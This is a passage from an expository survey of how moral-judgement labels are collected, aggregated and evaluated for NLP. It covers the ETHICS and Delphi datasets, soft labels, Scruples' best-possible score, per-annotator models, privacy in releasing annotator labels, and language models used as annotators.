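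The method can also correct for annotators' habits. If an annotator labels almost everything a violation, the method gives little weight to her "violation" labels and a lot to her rare "no violation" labels.

The method uses no independent evidence of who is right, so it rates Anna as reliable because her labels fit the overall pattern. If seven of ten annotators ignore religious allusions, it will probably treat those seven as accurate about purity and the three who notice the allusions as error-prone. The method also assumes that every item has one true label. That is reasonable when annotators apply a rule, but when they give their own views, "reliability" may only measure how conventional their opinions are.

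The method is also harder to use with eleven possible answers than with two, because it has to estimate 110 separate rates for each annotator, many of them from a handful of tweets. Hoover and colleagues used majority voting because it is simple and well known, but they recommend trying statistical models, including ones that take account of annotators' backgrounds. Such a model might learn that religious students mark purity more often than others, but someone would still have to decide whether those extra labels are correct.

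### Writing the answer first

Hendrycks and colleagues made most of the key for ETHICS in the opposite order: workers wrote examples to fit a label, and other workers then checked them. The writers were English speakers from the United States, Canada and Britain who had passed a qualification test. For the short commonsense items, they wrote one scenario in which the narrator does something clearly wrong and a similar one in which the narrator doesn't. The long commonsense items are Reddit posts.

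| Part of ETHICS | What the item contains | When an item stays |
|---|---|---|
| Commonsense, short | An act that is clearly wrong or not clearly wrong | Four of five relabelling workers agree |
| Commonsense, long | A Reddit post about a conflict | At least 100 votes, with 95% or more for one verdict |
| Justice | A reasonable or unreasonable ground for treating someone differently, or claim about what someone deserves | Four of five agree |
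| Deontology | A reasonable or unreasonable excuse for refusing a request, or duty that comes with a role | Four of five agree |
| Virtue ethics | A scenario and a character trait that it may or may not show | All three agree |
| Utilitarianism | Scenarios ranked by how pleasant they are | A majority of seven agree with the ranking |

Writing similar examples with different labels makes it harder for a model to succeed by reacting to single words. If one narrator returns a lost wallet and another keeps it, the model can't use the word "wallet" to tell the labels apart. But workers told to invent something clearly wrong tend to write textbook cases, so a model that scores well on them may not do as well on people's descriptions of their own conduct.

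The Reddit rule sets a higher threshold than four people out of five, at 95% of at least 100 votes, but it is less strict than it looks because the votes are upvotes on comments. For each verdict, Hendrycks and colleagues added up the upvotes on all the comments that clearly gave it, so a single popular comment could supply nearly all the votes. Readers can also upvote several comments, so 95% of the votes needn't come from 95% of the voters. The researchers then selected posts so that the two verdicts were equally common, which means the key can't show how often people who post on the forum are in the wrong.

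### What gets through the filter

A filter that requires four of five people to agree still lets some divisive items through by chance. Suppose people are evenly split on an item, so each relabelling worker is equally likely to answer "wrong" or "not wrong". Five workers can answer in 32 equally likely ways. In six of them, at least four workers choose the label the writer intended, so the item passes with that label 6/32, or 18.75%, of the time. In another six, at least four choose the opposite label.

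Hendrycks and colleagues don't spell out whether the four workers had to agree with the writer or only with each other. If agreeing with each other was enough, an evenly divisive item would stay 37.5% of the time. The chances are different when more people share the writer's view:

| Share of people who agree with the intended label | Four or more of five choose it | Four or more of five choose the opposite |
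|---|---|---|
| 50% | 18.75% | 18.75% |
| 60% | 34% | 9% |
| 70% | 53% | 3% |
| 80% | 74% | 0.7% |
| 90% | 92% | 0.05% |

The middle rows may matter more than the first. If three people in ten reject an item's label, the item is controversial, but it still has a better than even chance of being kept.

How many divisive items end up in the dataset also depends on how many the writers produced. Suppose they wrote 900 items on which 95% of people agree and 100 on which people are evenly split. If the workers had to confirm the intended label, about 880 of the first kind and 19 of the second would stay, so only 2% of the final items would be divisive. If the writers had produced 500 of each, the figure would be 16%. Hendrycks and colleagues told writers to avoid subjects like capital punishment, which probably reduced the number of divisive items, but they report only how many items were left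 after filtering. If they had also reported how many they discarded, readers could estimate how many divisive items got through.

More relabelling workers would also have helped. With ten workers instead of five and the same 80% threshold, an item that splits people evenly would pass with its intended label only 5.5% of the time. Under the rule for virtue ethics, which required all three workers to agree, such an item passes 12.5% of the time. The rule for utilitarianism is the weakest, because when a set contains a single pair of scenarios and people are evenly split about which is more pleasant, a majority of seven workers will confirm the writer's ranking half of the time.

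Hendrycks and colleagues had ten English-speaking annotators in India relabel each short commonsense item in the test set. The majority label matched the key on 93.9% of items. The researchers suspect that misunderstandings, such as of idioms, caused many of the mismatches. This is hard to confirm because they didn't have ten new Americans do the same task. If Americans had also rejected some of the labels, errors in the key would be the more likely explanation for those mismatches. The remaining 6.1% therefore can't be treated as an error rate or a measure of cultural difference. In the dataset's documentation, the researchers answer "Unknown" to the question of whether it contains errors.

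### Two philosophers check the labels

Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin (2024), in *Is ETHICS about ethics?*, relabelled a random sample of ETHICS. Both trained as academic philosophers. They examined 100 items from each of the three parts named after moral theories: deontology, utilitarianism and virtue ethics. Their main findings were:

- They disagreed with the key on 19% of the utilitarianism pairs.
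- 17% of the utilitarianism items and 8% of the deontology items needed more context.
- Someone could answer 18% of the deontology items without any ethical reasoning, just by knowing what is physically impossible.

The first figure comes from only 100 items, so the rate for all utilitarianism pairs could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 28%. The findings about context and physical impossibility don't necessarily mean the labels are wrong. For example, if someone refuses to walk a dog because he is on the Moon, "unreasonable" may be the right label, but the item doesn't test much ethics.

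Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin also dispute what the labels are said to measure. In the utilitarianism part, workers rank scenarios by how pleasant they are for the person in them, but only hedonistic utilitarians think that pleasure and pain are all that matter. In the deontology part, items test whether a model can apply everyday rules, which a utilitarian may also accept because following them has good results. This is a persuasive argument against taking a high score to mean that a model grasps the theory. It doesn't show that individual labels are wrong, since a worker can correctly rank two scenarios by pleasantness even if "utilitarianism" is the wrong name for the ranking.

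The 19% can't be read as the share of wrong labels either. The key is meant to record what a typical American would usually find more pleasant. If it did this perfectly, and 81% of people agreed with it on every pair, a randomly chosen person would still disagree with it 19% of the time. One of the published examples says that learning you have cancer on your birthday is more pleasant than learning it on your wedding day. Someone could disagree with that without being obviously mistaken, unlike someone who preferred swallowing a laundry detergent pod to eating a sour apple, another of the examples.

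Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin argue that their training in philosophy makes their labels more "expert" than the crowdworkers'. That seems right for some of what they checked. Philosophers are used to noticing that a verdict depends on an unstated fact, or that a question has nothing to do with ethics, and other readers can check such points. But a philosophy degree doesn't help anyone judge what a typical American enjoys, and it may even hurt if philosophers are unusually willing to entertain odd readings.

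The same problem would arise with the commonsense items, which the audit did not cover even though they are the closest to labelling moral violations. Their labels depend on what people generally think, so the best check would be to ask a few dozen new people about each item in a random sample. If most of them rejected a label, it would be wrong by the dataset's own definition. Philosophers could read the same sample for missing context. Until someone does this, nobody knows how often the commonsense labels are wrong. It would be a mistake to apply the 19% to these items, because they went through a stricter filter and the question was different.

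### What wrong labels do to scores

A model that answers every question correctly will lose points wherever the key is wrong. If there are two possible labels, a model's true accuracy is a, and a share e of the labels are wrong in a way that has nothing to do with the model's own mistakes, its expected score is:

score = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

The second part comes from questions that the model and the key both get wrong, so their answers match. If 5% of labels are wrong, a perfect model scores 95%, a model that is actually 90% accurate scores 86%, and one that is 80% accurate scores 77%. The gap between the last two shrinks from ten points to nine, but their order stays the same, apart from chance variation.

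The ranking of two models can change if the errors in the key follow a pattern that one model has learned. Suppose a test has 1,000 items and 50 wrong labels. The first model gives the right answer to all 50 mislabelled items and to 900 of the others, so it is right 95% of the time but scores only 90%. The second gives the key's wrong answer to all 50 and the right answer to 920 of the others, so it is right 92% of the time but scores 97%. This could easily happen when one of the models trained on labels from the same workers who made the test, because it could have picked up their habits.

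The utilitarianism scores are another reason to doubt that 19% of those labels are simply wrong. If they were, and the errors were random, even a perfect model should score only about 81%. ALBERT-xxlarge, a model Hendrycks and colleagues trained on the dataset in 2020, scored 81.9% on the ordinary test, though it was far from perfect on the other parts. Perhaps the test set is cleaner than the rest of the data because it went through an extra round of consensus checks. The model may also have learned the workers' tastes, including some that the two philosophers don't share.

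Wrong labels lower a model's score much more when items are scored in groups. In the justice and deontology parts, a model gets credit for a group of related items only if it labels all of them correctly. Random guessing scores 6.3%, or one in sixteen, as you'd expect with four items per group. If each label has an independent 5% chance of being wrong, all four are right only 81% of the time, so a perfect model would fail about one group in five.

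ETHICS also has a "hard" test set, which may contain more wrong labels than the ordinary one. To build it, Hendrycks and colleagues trained two small language models on most of the data, tested them on the rest, repeated this with different splits, and kept the items on which the models did worst. They wanted to remove items that a model can answer from superficial cues. But a model also scores badly on an item when its answer is right but the label is wrong.

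Suppose 5% of labels are wrong and the small models give the true answer 80% of the time. Out of every 1,000 items, the models would appear to fail on 40 of the 50 mislabelled ones and 190 of the 950 correctly labelled ones, so about 17% of the "hard" items would have a wrong label. The researchers describe the extra consensus checks only for the ordinary test set.

Changing the selection of items did change the models' ranking. On the ordinary commonsense test, BERT-large scored 88.5% and GPT-3, which was given a few examples rather than trained on the dataset, scored 73.3%. On the hard test, BERT-large fell to 51.1% and GPT-3 only to 66.0%. This is probably mostly because the two small models used to select the hard items were relatives of BERT, so the procedure selected items that BERT-like models tend to get wrong. Wrong labels may also have contributed, but nobody has reread the hard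 items to check.

### A moral textbook made of other people's labels

Labels can be reused to answer questions very different from the one the annotators were asked. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, introduced Delphi, a language model that gives verdicts such as "it's rude" on short descriptions of behaviour. They trained it on 1.7 million judgements, which they called the Commonsense Norm Bank and described as a "moral textbook" for machines. They took the judgements from existing datasets and used templates to turn them into questions and answers.

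In a later journal article, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, list these sources:

| Source | Judgements | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Social Chemistry 101 | 1.5 million | Crowdworkers' rules of thumb about everyday situations |
| Moral Stories | 144,000 | Short stories with a moral and an immoral action |
| Social Bias Frames | 28,000 | Social media posts labelled for offensiveness and bias |
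| ETHICS | 21,000 | The commonsense scenarios |

The total overstates how much human judgement went into the collection. Social Chemistry has only about 292,000 rules, so many of its 1.5 million entries must come from the same rules. The ETHICS entries, which had passed that dataset's consensus filters, make up about 1% of the whole. Combining the sources also hides that annotators answered three different questions: whether a post is offensive, whether an act is clearly wrong, and what rule of thumb applies to a situation. Someone using the Norm Bank sees all the answers as moral judgements.

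The linguist Hagen Blix and several computer scientists and other researchers criticised the project soon after it appeared. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (Talat, Blix and colleagues, 2021) and a longer paper, *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (Talat, Blix and colleagues, 2022), raise four objections about the labels.

They argue, first, that many of the judgements aren't moral ones. Delphi calls drinking soy milk "bad" for someone with a soy allergy, which is sensible advice about health. Answers to "should" questions may not be moral judgements either, because "Should I do my homework?" could be about the rules, the speaker's goals or what the speaker wants. An annotator who answers "yes" may have had any of these in mind.

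They also object that the descriptions leave out too much, such as who is stealing and from whom in "Stealing money if you are bored". Even a phrase that seems complete can have two meanings. In one of Delphi's examples, "stabbing someone with a cheeseburger" could mean that the cheeseburger is the weapon or that the victim is holding it.

The third objection is about who the annotators were. The early version of the Delphi paper repeatedly called the data diverse, but the annotators are overwhelmingly white and American in the source datasets that report demographics. Talat and colleagues add that even a demographically diverse group may not hold diverse moral views, so researchers would have to ask about those views directly.

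Talat and colleagues object most fundamentally to treating the average opinion as the right one. In 1907 the scientist Francis Galton reported that visitors to a livestock show had, on average, guessed the weight of an ox very accurately. Talat and colleagues argue that an ox's weight can be checked, while a moral question has no such answer to compare the average with. Majorities have also been badly wrong. In parts of Europe, for example, most people hold prejudiced views about Roma people, and an answer key based on their votes would record those views as correct.

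This last objection applies to using an answer key to tell people what is right, but not to a key meant only to record what certain people said. Talat and colleagues argue that a system which outputs moral verdicts can't avoid telling people what is right. An answer like "it's wrong" is guidance on how to act, even if the developers meant it as a prediction of what American crowdworkers would say.

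Jiang and colleagues reply that Delphi is descriptive. In the revised preprint, they compare it to the philosopher John Rawls's 1951 proposal to collect many people's judgements about particular cases and look for the principles behind them. They say they started from examples because AI systems were poor at applying abstract rules to complicated situations, and because a large collection of other people's judgements leaves less room for the researchers' own values.

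In the journal version, Jiang and colleagues accept more of the criticism. They describe Delphi as predicting the judgements of US participants and say that the Norm Bank comes mostly from educated, white crowdworkers. They release the data "without necessarily endorsing the correctness or appropriateness" of the judgements. They concede that a model trained this way can absorb the workers' shared prejudices, and propose adding top-down principles to correct them. In his later work, Rawls argued that principles and particular judgements should correct each other.

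The Delphi preprint reports that the model predicts "the correct judgment" 92.8% of the time, which assumes that the crowdworkers' labels are right. The journal version accurately describes the same figure as how often Delphi's predictions match those labels. However, it still calls the Norm Bank a textbook and describes other models' matching answers as correct.

GPT-4 matched the labels 79.5% of the time, but unlike Delphi, it hadn't trained on the Norm Bank. Delphi could learn, for instance, whether the workers tended to call a harmless oddity "okay" or "weird". Some of Delphi's 13-point lead may therefore come from training on these labels rather than from a better ability to predict what people think.

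The journal version partly answers the objection about non-moral judgements. Jiang and colleagues cite psychologists who doubt that a coherent line separates moral rules from social conventions, and say they deliberately included both. That would justify including rudeness, but it is a weaker defence of including allergies, because someone who drinks the wrong milk alone at home breaks neither a moral rule nor a convention.

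### Deciding in advance what counts as confirmed

Liga and colleagues tried to make these distinctions with annotators' help. They used pairs of short phrases in which one was meant to be better than the other, such as comforting a crying child and mocking it. Some pairs were meant to differ morally, and others by another standard, such as prudence or etiquette. A third group described things or situations, with no judgment of anyone's conduct. The researchers treated their own labels as guesses for other people to check.

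Five annotators rated 242 pairs without knowing which group a pair belonged to. They worked alone, and the researchers asked them not to use an AI assistant. Before collecting any ratings, Liga and colleagues had decided that a pair would stay only if it met all of these conditions:

- At least four of the five annotators chose the intended version as better.
- At least four gave ratings that put the pair in the intended group.
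- The median rating for "moral", on a scale from 0 to 3, was at least 2 for moral pairs and at most 1 for all others.
- No more than two annotators flagged the pair as unclear.
- Every annotator answered the questions that decided the matter.

Of the 242 pairs, 227 (94%) passed, including 80 of the 89 moral pairs, 107 of the 113 pairs about other standards and all 40 descriptive pairs. The researchers report that the other 15 failed because fewer than four annotators put each pair in the intended group, usually because a second standard seemed just as relevant. No pair failed because of an annotator's choice of the better version or an "unclear" flag.

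Fixing the rule in advance prevents researchers from choosing a threshold, after seeing the ratings, that keeps the items they like. Liga and colleagues had also planned what to do if too few pairs of one kind passed. Too few prudence pairs did, so the same annotators rated 17 more pairs from a reserve. Without a plan, it would have been hard to tell whether the researchers were adding pairs just to get the result they wanted.

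The rule is no stricter than the ETHICS filter in one respect. Both require four of five people to agree, so a pair whose group divides people evenly could still meet that condition by luck 18.75% of the time. The rule's advantage is that readers can see how much this is likely to matter. Since 94% of the pairs passed, very few can have divided people evenly. All five annotators agreed on both the better version and the group for 170 pairs, and the researchers could repeat their analysis on those alone.

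The ratings also suggest that annotators can separate moral standards from other kinds, at least in clear cases. They largely agreed on whether a pair involved a moral standard, another standard or no judgment of conduct, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.851 before any pairs were removed. Agreement on how much worse the worse version was reached only 0.335. The researchers had written the pairs to be easy to classify, so the high agreement on categories doesn't settle the psychologists' dispute about morality and convention. The rule also tends to remove cases where the two overlap. For example, mocking a host's cooking in front of the other guests is both rude and unkind, and the final set would exclude it if annotators gave both standards the same rating.

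## Should disagreement be settled or kept in the data?

The main reason to settle disagreements before publishing a dataset is that a test of whether a model recognises moral violations needs an answer key. If a model says that pushing a stranger down the stairs for fun is "not wrong", the test should record a mistake, even if a few annotators gave the same answer.

Keeping every answer can make such clear cases look disputed. Suppose everyone thinks the push is wrong, but each annotator clicks the wrong button 5% of the time. About 5% of the labels will then be "not wrong", and a model that has to predict the labels will score best if it treats the push as slightly controversial. A majority vote would nearly always remove this noise. Some uses also require a single answer, since a filter must either delete a post or leave it up.

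The opposing position is called data perspectivism. Basile, Cabitza and colleagues (2021), in *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*, argue that people can label the same thing differently without any of them being wrong. If annotators split over whether someone should report a friend to the police, taking a majority vote discards part of what the researchers wanted to measure and presents the majority's opinion as the truth. In the weak version, researchers collect many opinions but may still combine them into one label. In the strong version, they use all the labels to train and test models.

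Basile and colleagues admit that keeping disagreement in the data has drawbacks. Researchers have to pay more annotators, most standard training methods expect one label per item, and models are harder to test without a single right answer. Basile and colleagues also list separating real differences of opinion from errors as an open problem, which is a serious difficulty for anyone who wants to treat the spread of answers as meaningful.

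Settling disagreement mostly suits projects where annotators apply a rule, and keeping it mostly suits projects where they give their own views. Both kinds of project have good reason to store the individual labels, because researchers can take a majority vote from them later but can't recover them from the majority label.

### Scoring a model against a split

A soft label records the share of annotators who gave each answer. If seven out of ten annotators say it was wrong to read the flatmate's letters, the soft label is 70% "wrong" and 30% "not wrong". The model then has to forecast these shares, and researchers often score its forecast with cross-entropy:

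H(p, q) = −Σ p(k) ln q(k)

Here p(k) is the share of annotators who gave answer k, q(k) is the model's forecast of that share, and a lower score is better. A model that forecasts exactly 70% and 30% scores −(0.7 × ln 0.7 + 0.3 × ln 0.3), or 0.61. The table compares this score with those of other forecasts.

| Forecast for "wrong" | Cross-entropy, soft label | Cross-entropy, majority label only | Manhattan distance from soft label |
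|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.61 | 0.36 | 0 |
| 95% | 0.93 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.4 |
| 20% | 1.19 | 1.61 | 1.0 |

The 95% forecast gets the best score when the key is only the majority label. When the key is the soft label, it scores worse than a 50% forecast, because it gives only a 5% probability to the answer chosen by the three annotators who disagreed.

Cross-entropy is awkward to interpret because a perfect forecast scores 0.61 on this item but 0 on an item where everyone agrees. Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025) replaced it with measures of distance in a competition to predict disagreement, described in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*. One of these, Manhattan distance, adds up the differences between the forecast shares and the real ones, so a perfect forecast always scores 0.

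For rating scales, the competition used Wasserstein distance, which also accounts for how far apart the ratings are. If every annotator rates an act 2 out of 5, a prediction of all 3s is at a distance of 1 and a prediction of all 5s is at a distance of 3. Manhattan distance would be 2 for both. None of the competition's four datasets was about morality, but this measure would suit acceptability ratings well.

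A soft label from a few annotators is only a rough estimate. If seven out of ten annotators call an act wrong, the true share in the population they came from could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 90%. The estimate is even rougher with three annotators. If 70% of people think an act is wrong, three randomly chosen annotators will all give the same answer 37% of the time, and the soft label will then show no disagreement.

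With enough answers, soft labels can reveal failures that a majority key hides. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Nozza and colleagues, 2026) collected 51,776 verdicts on 1,618 dilemmas from Reddit, about 32 per dilemma, and asked each model for as many verdicts as people had given. The models' answers were close to people's where nearly everyone agreed. Where people were almost evenly split, the share of GPT models' answers that called the behaviour acceptable differed from the human share by about 34 percentage points on average. Chance explains some of this gap, since two groups of 32 people from an evenly divided population would differ by about 10 points. But the models also tended to repeat the same verdict.

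### Scruples and the best possible score

No model can predict every individual answer to a question that divides people, so it is hard to know what a good score would be. *Scruples* (Lourie, Le Bras and Choi, 2020) proposes a way to estimate the best possible score.

Lourie and colleagues' dataset has 32,766 posts from "Am I the Asshole?" and 626,714 verdicts from direct replies to them. The median post has eight verdicts. Unlike ETHICS, the dataset counts comments rather than upvotes and keeps divisive posts. A model has to predict what share of commenters will blame the author, the other person, both or neither, or ask for more information.

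To define the best possible score, they imagine an oracle that knows what share of the whole community would give each verdict, but not which members happened to comment. Nobody knows these shares, so they estimate the oracle's score in three steps:

1. Use all the posts to fit a Dirichlet distribution, which describes how the shares vary from post to post, including how common lopsided verdicts are.
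2. For each post, combine this distribution with the post's own verdicts to find which shares are plausible. If only three people commented and all blamed the author, for example, the estimate for "author" will be below 100%.
3. Calculate the score the oracle would get on average across the plausible shares.

In simulations where the researchers knew the true shares, the estimated cross-entropy was within about 1% of the oracle's real score, even with three annotators per item.

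Lourie and colleagues also made 10,000 pairs of short actions from the posts' titles, such as telling a family to keep their toddler quiet in a library and putting parsley on a roommate's scrambled eggs. At least five crowdworkers chose the less ethical action in each pair. (All five who judged this one chose the library.) These are the cross-entropy scores on the test sets:

| Forecast | Reddit posts | Pairs of actions |
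|---|---|---|
| Same probability for every answer | 1.609 | 0.693 |
| RoBERTa, trained on majority labels | 1.046 | 0.577 |
| RoBERTa, trained on all the verdicts | 1.030 | 0.566 |
| Estimated best possible | 0.742 | 0.498 |

RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, scored much closer to the best possible result on the pairs than on the posts. The researchers suggest that its difficulty with the posts came more from following complicated stories than from making basic moral judgements.

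The table probably overstates how well RoBERTa did on the posts. Always predicting the overall share of each verdict (54% for the other person, 30% for the author and so on), regardless of the post, would score about 1.13 if the average post resembles the total. RoBERTa's score was only about a quarter of the way from that baseline to the best possible score.

Lourie and colleagues changed the last layer of the model version trained on all the verdicts so that it could represent two kinds of uncertainty. An ordinary forecast of 50% doesn't distinguish between a likely even split and a likely near-unanimous result whose direction is uncertain. The new layer instead produces a positive number for each verdict. With two possible verdicts, the outputs 50 and 50 give the same average forecast of 50% as 0.5 and 0.5, but the first pair means that an even split is very likely, while the second means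 that a lopsided result in either direction is more likely.

This distinction would help someone decide which posts need more annotators, but it didn't improve the forecasts. On the development set, training on ordinary soft labels and using the new layer both gave a cross-entropy of 1.027, compared with 1.043 for majority labels.

The "best possible" score also depends on treating the comments as independent opinions, although commenters can see each other's verdicts. Comments that are jokes or that misread the story count as differences of opinion too. The score is a target for predicting what people on this forum will write, and a model could reach it without making good moral judgements.

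### A separate layer for each annotator

Soft labels don't show who disagreed. If three annotators label 99 items and split two to one on all of them, the dissenter might be the same person every time, or each annotator might dissent on 33 items. The soft labels could be identical in both cases, but the first suggests that one person has a different standard or has misunderstood the guide.

In *Quantifying Annotator Reliability in Moral Classification of Texts*, Ren outlined a model that learns how each annotator labels. Ren and colleagues developed the idea in a full study in June 2026, using the Twitter corpus. BERT, a language model, estimates whether a tweet expresses the virtue of a foundation, the vice or neither. Its estimate is the same for every annotator, so the researchers added a layer that adjusts it for each person.

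The simple version of this layer learns a fixed bias for each annotator and label. If an annotator marks harm unusually often, the model raises its estimate that she will mark harm, by the same amount for every tweet. With 23 annotators and three labels, this takes only 69 numbers per foundation. The fuller version learns a linear transformation for each annotator, so the adjustment can depend on the tweet.

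Ren and colleagues used macro F1 to measure how well the models predicted individual labels. The F1 score for a label is high only if the model finds most cases of that label and raises few false alarms. Macro F1 is the average of the scores for the three labels, so the rare virtues and vices count as much as "neither".

| Foundation | Same answer for everyone | Simple bias | Fuller layer | Gain from fuller layer |
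|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purity | 56.3 | 62.7 | 72.9 | 16.6 |
| Authority | 57.3 | 64.6 | 71.3 | 14.0 |
| Loyalty | 62.1 | 64.3 | 70.0 | 7.9 |
| Care | 67.4 | 70.2 | 75.1 | 7.7 |
| Fairness | 69.7 | 71.1 | 74.9 | 5.2 |
| Overall | 62.6 | 66.8 | 72.8 | 10.2 |

The fuller layer raised the overall score by 10.2 points, which is good evidence that the annotators' disagreements weren't just noise. Some gain was almost inevitable, though, because if two students mark a tweet for loyalty and a third doesn't, a model that gives everyone the same answer has to be wrong about at least one of them.

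The researchers point out that loyalty, authority and purity, which had lower Krippendorff's alphas, gained more than care and fairness. They connect this to evidence that fewer people endorse these three foundations. Authority and purity fit the explanation well, but loyalty gained 7.9 points, hardly more than the 7.7 for care.

Trager and colleagues found much weaker evidence for personalisation in their Reddit corpus. They showed language models 10, 20 or 30 comments labelled by one annotator, then had the models predict that person's other labels. They compared these predictions with ones the models made from the definitions in the annotation guide. The researchers report "modest gains" from personalisation in the main text but call the study "inconclusive" in an appendix, because which method did better depended on the model and the measure.

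Even the gains may have had little to do with individual annotators. When predicting the annotators' combined label, one model, Qwen3, scored 0.54 with the definitions and 0.76 with 30 examples, on a measure that gives partial credit for similar labels. Combined labels don't reflect any one annotator's perspective, so examples seem to help mainly by showing how people use the categories. A better test would be to give the model one annotator's examples and have it predict another's labels.

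The two results don't necessarily conflict, because Trager and colleagues used at most 30 examples per annotator, while the Twitter corpus has thousands of labels per annotator on average. Prompting with examples also worked in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (Ignatev, Li and colleagues, 2025), which used it to predict individual annotators' labels in the competition on disagreement, then combined the predictions into soft labels that scored competitively.

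### Perspectives, habits and topics

A model can predict an annotator's labels without learning anything about her values. Ren and colleagues replaced the biases in their simple layer with counts of how often each annotator used each label relative to everyone else, and the model did about as well. They argue that the learned biases contain more information than the counts because the two differ in size. But if the extra information doesn't improve the predictions, there is little reason to think it reflects a moral perspective.

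An annotator who almost never marks purity may be a secular reader who rarely sees anything as sacred, or she may have skipped the guide's page on purity. The layer would learn the same numbers in either case. In the earlier outline, Ren described the fuller design as measuring each annotator's accuracy against a "hidden ground truth", much as Dawid and Skene's method does. The later study presents a similar layer as capturing perspectives. The labels alone do not show which description is right.

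Annotators also worked in groups that labelled different tweets, so an annotator's identity is a clue to the topic. If one student labelled mostly protest tweets and another mostly hurricane tweets, the first will probably have marked subversion more often, even if both would label any given tweet the same way. The layer could then encode a difference between topics as a difference between annotators. This may not matter much, because BERT can often detect the topic from the words, but comparing annotators only on tweets they all labelled would be safer.

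It is also unclear why the model has 23 annotators when Hoover and colleagues describe 13. If some students received a new annotator number for each topic, the layer would be even more likely to mix differences between people with differences between topics.

One of the study's results suggests that what the layer learns doesn't transfer well. To get a single answer for each tweet, the researchers had the model predict how all 23 annotators would label it and averaged the predictions. The simple version matched the majority labels about as well as a BERT model trained on them, but the fuller version did substantially worse. Ren and colleagues blame this on having to predict how annotators would label topics they had never seen. That is plausible, but someone's moral outlook should at least partly carry over to a new topic.

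A model with a separate layer for each annotator can't predict the views of someone outside the pool unless that person first labels some tweets or the model has other information about them. *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023) uses demographic details and answers to a survey about online preferences to predict ratings. It can make a prediction for anyone who fills in the survey, although people with the same answers may still disagree.

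### Whose spread counts?

A soft label depends on who the annotators are. Suppose 10% of liberals and 60% of conservatives would mark a post for purity. A pool with 80% liberals and 20% conservatives gives a soft label of 20%, while an evenly balanced pool gives 35%. Someone has to choose the mix of annotators, and keeping every label doesn't make that choice easier.

Existing moral datasets draw on narrow pools of annotators. Trager and colleagues' annotators were students at one private university who leaned liberal and came from families richer than the American average. The verdicts in Scruples come from Reddit users who chose to judge strangers' disputes. The spread of labels in either dataset may still be useful for studying how people disagree, but it doesn't measure public opinion.

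Even a perfectly representative soft label would only describe opinion. Perspectivism keeps minority views that a majority vote would discard, but it gives no way to tell whether one of them is a neglected insight or a prejudice.

### Releasing every annotator's labels

Later users can only work with the detail that a dataset's builders publish. Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz (2021), in *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*, describe four levels:

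1. One combined label per item.
2. The share of annotators who gave each answer.
3. Each annotator's labels, under an anonymous number.
4. The same, with information about the annotators, such as their age, politics or values.

The second level is enough to train and test models on soft labels, and to apply a stricter voting rule than the builders used. The third is needed to check whether a low kappa comes from one unusual annotator, or to model annotators individually. The fourth lets users check whether the majority label favours some groups.

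Prabhakaran and colleagues ran this kind of check on published data. In a dataset of emotions in Reddit comments, the majority label for "disgust" had a kappa below 0.3 with the labels of 27 of the 82 annotators. This may be partly because disgust was rare, which lowers kappa. In a dataset of positive and negative sentiment, the majority label agreed slightly better with White annotators (0.42 on average) than with Black annotators (0.37), and agreement did not differ significantly by gender or politics. These gaps are modest, but users who had only the majority labels could not have looked for them.

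Keeping each annotator's labels together under an ID number reduces privacy, an especially serious problem for moral labels. Hundreds of one person's judgments on abortion, religion and sex amount to a profile of their beliefs. The risk is greater when annotators give their own views than when they apply a guide.

Replacing annotators' names with random numbers protects them well in some fields. According to *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* (2025), releasing individual labels for medical images usually carries little risk, because the annotators are consenting professionals and identifying them would take a lot of prior knowledge. That argument is weaker for a moral dataset labelled by five students in one laboratory, especially if the release also gives their religion, sexual orientation and household income. A former classmate might easily recognise one of them.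 Trager and colleagues collected these details and provide them only on request.

Researchers can also limit what they collect. The method in *You Are What You Annotate* (2023) requires a record of which labels came from the same person, but no demographic details. *When the Majority is Wrong* instead uses survey answers without linking each person's ratings. A larger pool of annotators should make individuals harder to identify, and *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023) shows that a model can learn from 5,002 annotators at once. But such a model is still trained to predict each person's answers, so its builders would also have to combine the predictions before sharing them.

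## Can language models replace or check human annotators?

Researchers now get many of their moral labels from language models. *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026) used GPT-OSS-120B to produce 25,352 labels and ratings of other models' moral reasoning, and used human annotators to check its output. Whether a model's labels are as good as a person's depends on the model, the question and how the researchers define a correct label.

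### Small models against a trained classifier

Trager and colleagues tested two open models with 8 billion parameters, Llama 3 and Ministral, on their Reddit comments. They prompted the models with no examples, then with five. They also tuned a small part of Llama on the corpus and trained all of BERT, a much smaller and older model. The table gives the best F1 score for each method, measured against the label that at least half of the annotators chose.

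| Method | Care | Loyalty | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 0.41 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| Prompt with five examples | 0.44 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Llama, lightly tuned | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| BERT, trained on the Reddit corpus | 0.62 | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| BERT, trained on the Twitter corpus | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.34 |

The researchers conclude that this kind of task still needs large sets of human labels. The last row suggests that much of BERT's lead came from learning how these particular students labelled Reddit comments. When BERT learned from other students' labels on tweets, its score for care fell to the level of the prompted models, although it stayed ahead on loyalty and purity. Results from 8-billion-parameter models from 2024 are also weak evidence of what the best models can do in late 2026.

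### Ranking models among the annotators

*Beyond Human Judgment* (Skorski and Landowska, 2025) tested three much larger models: Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick. The texts came from the Twitter and Reddit corpora and a collection of news passages that 654 crowdworkers had labelled. The models marked which of the five older foundations each text expressed. Virtues and vices counted together, so the results concern moral content in general rather than violations alone.

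The researchers used a version of Dawid and Skene's method, rather than a majority vote, to estimate the true labels and each annotator's error rates. They treated the model as one more annotator, then ranked it and the people by balanced accuracy. This is the average of two percentages, the texts with a foundation in which an annotator recognises it and the texts without it that the annotator leaves unmarked.

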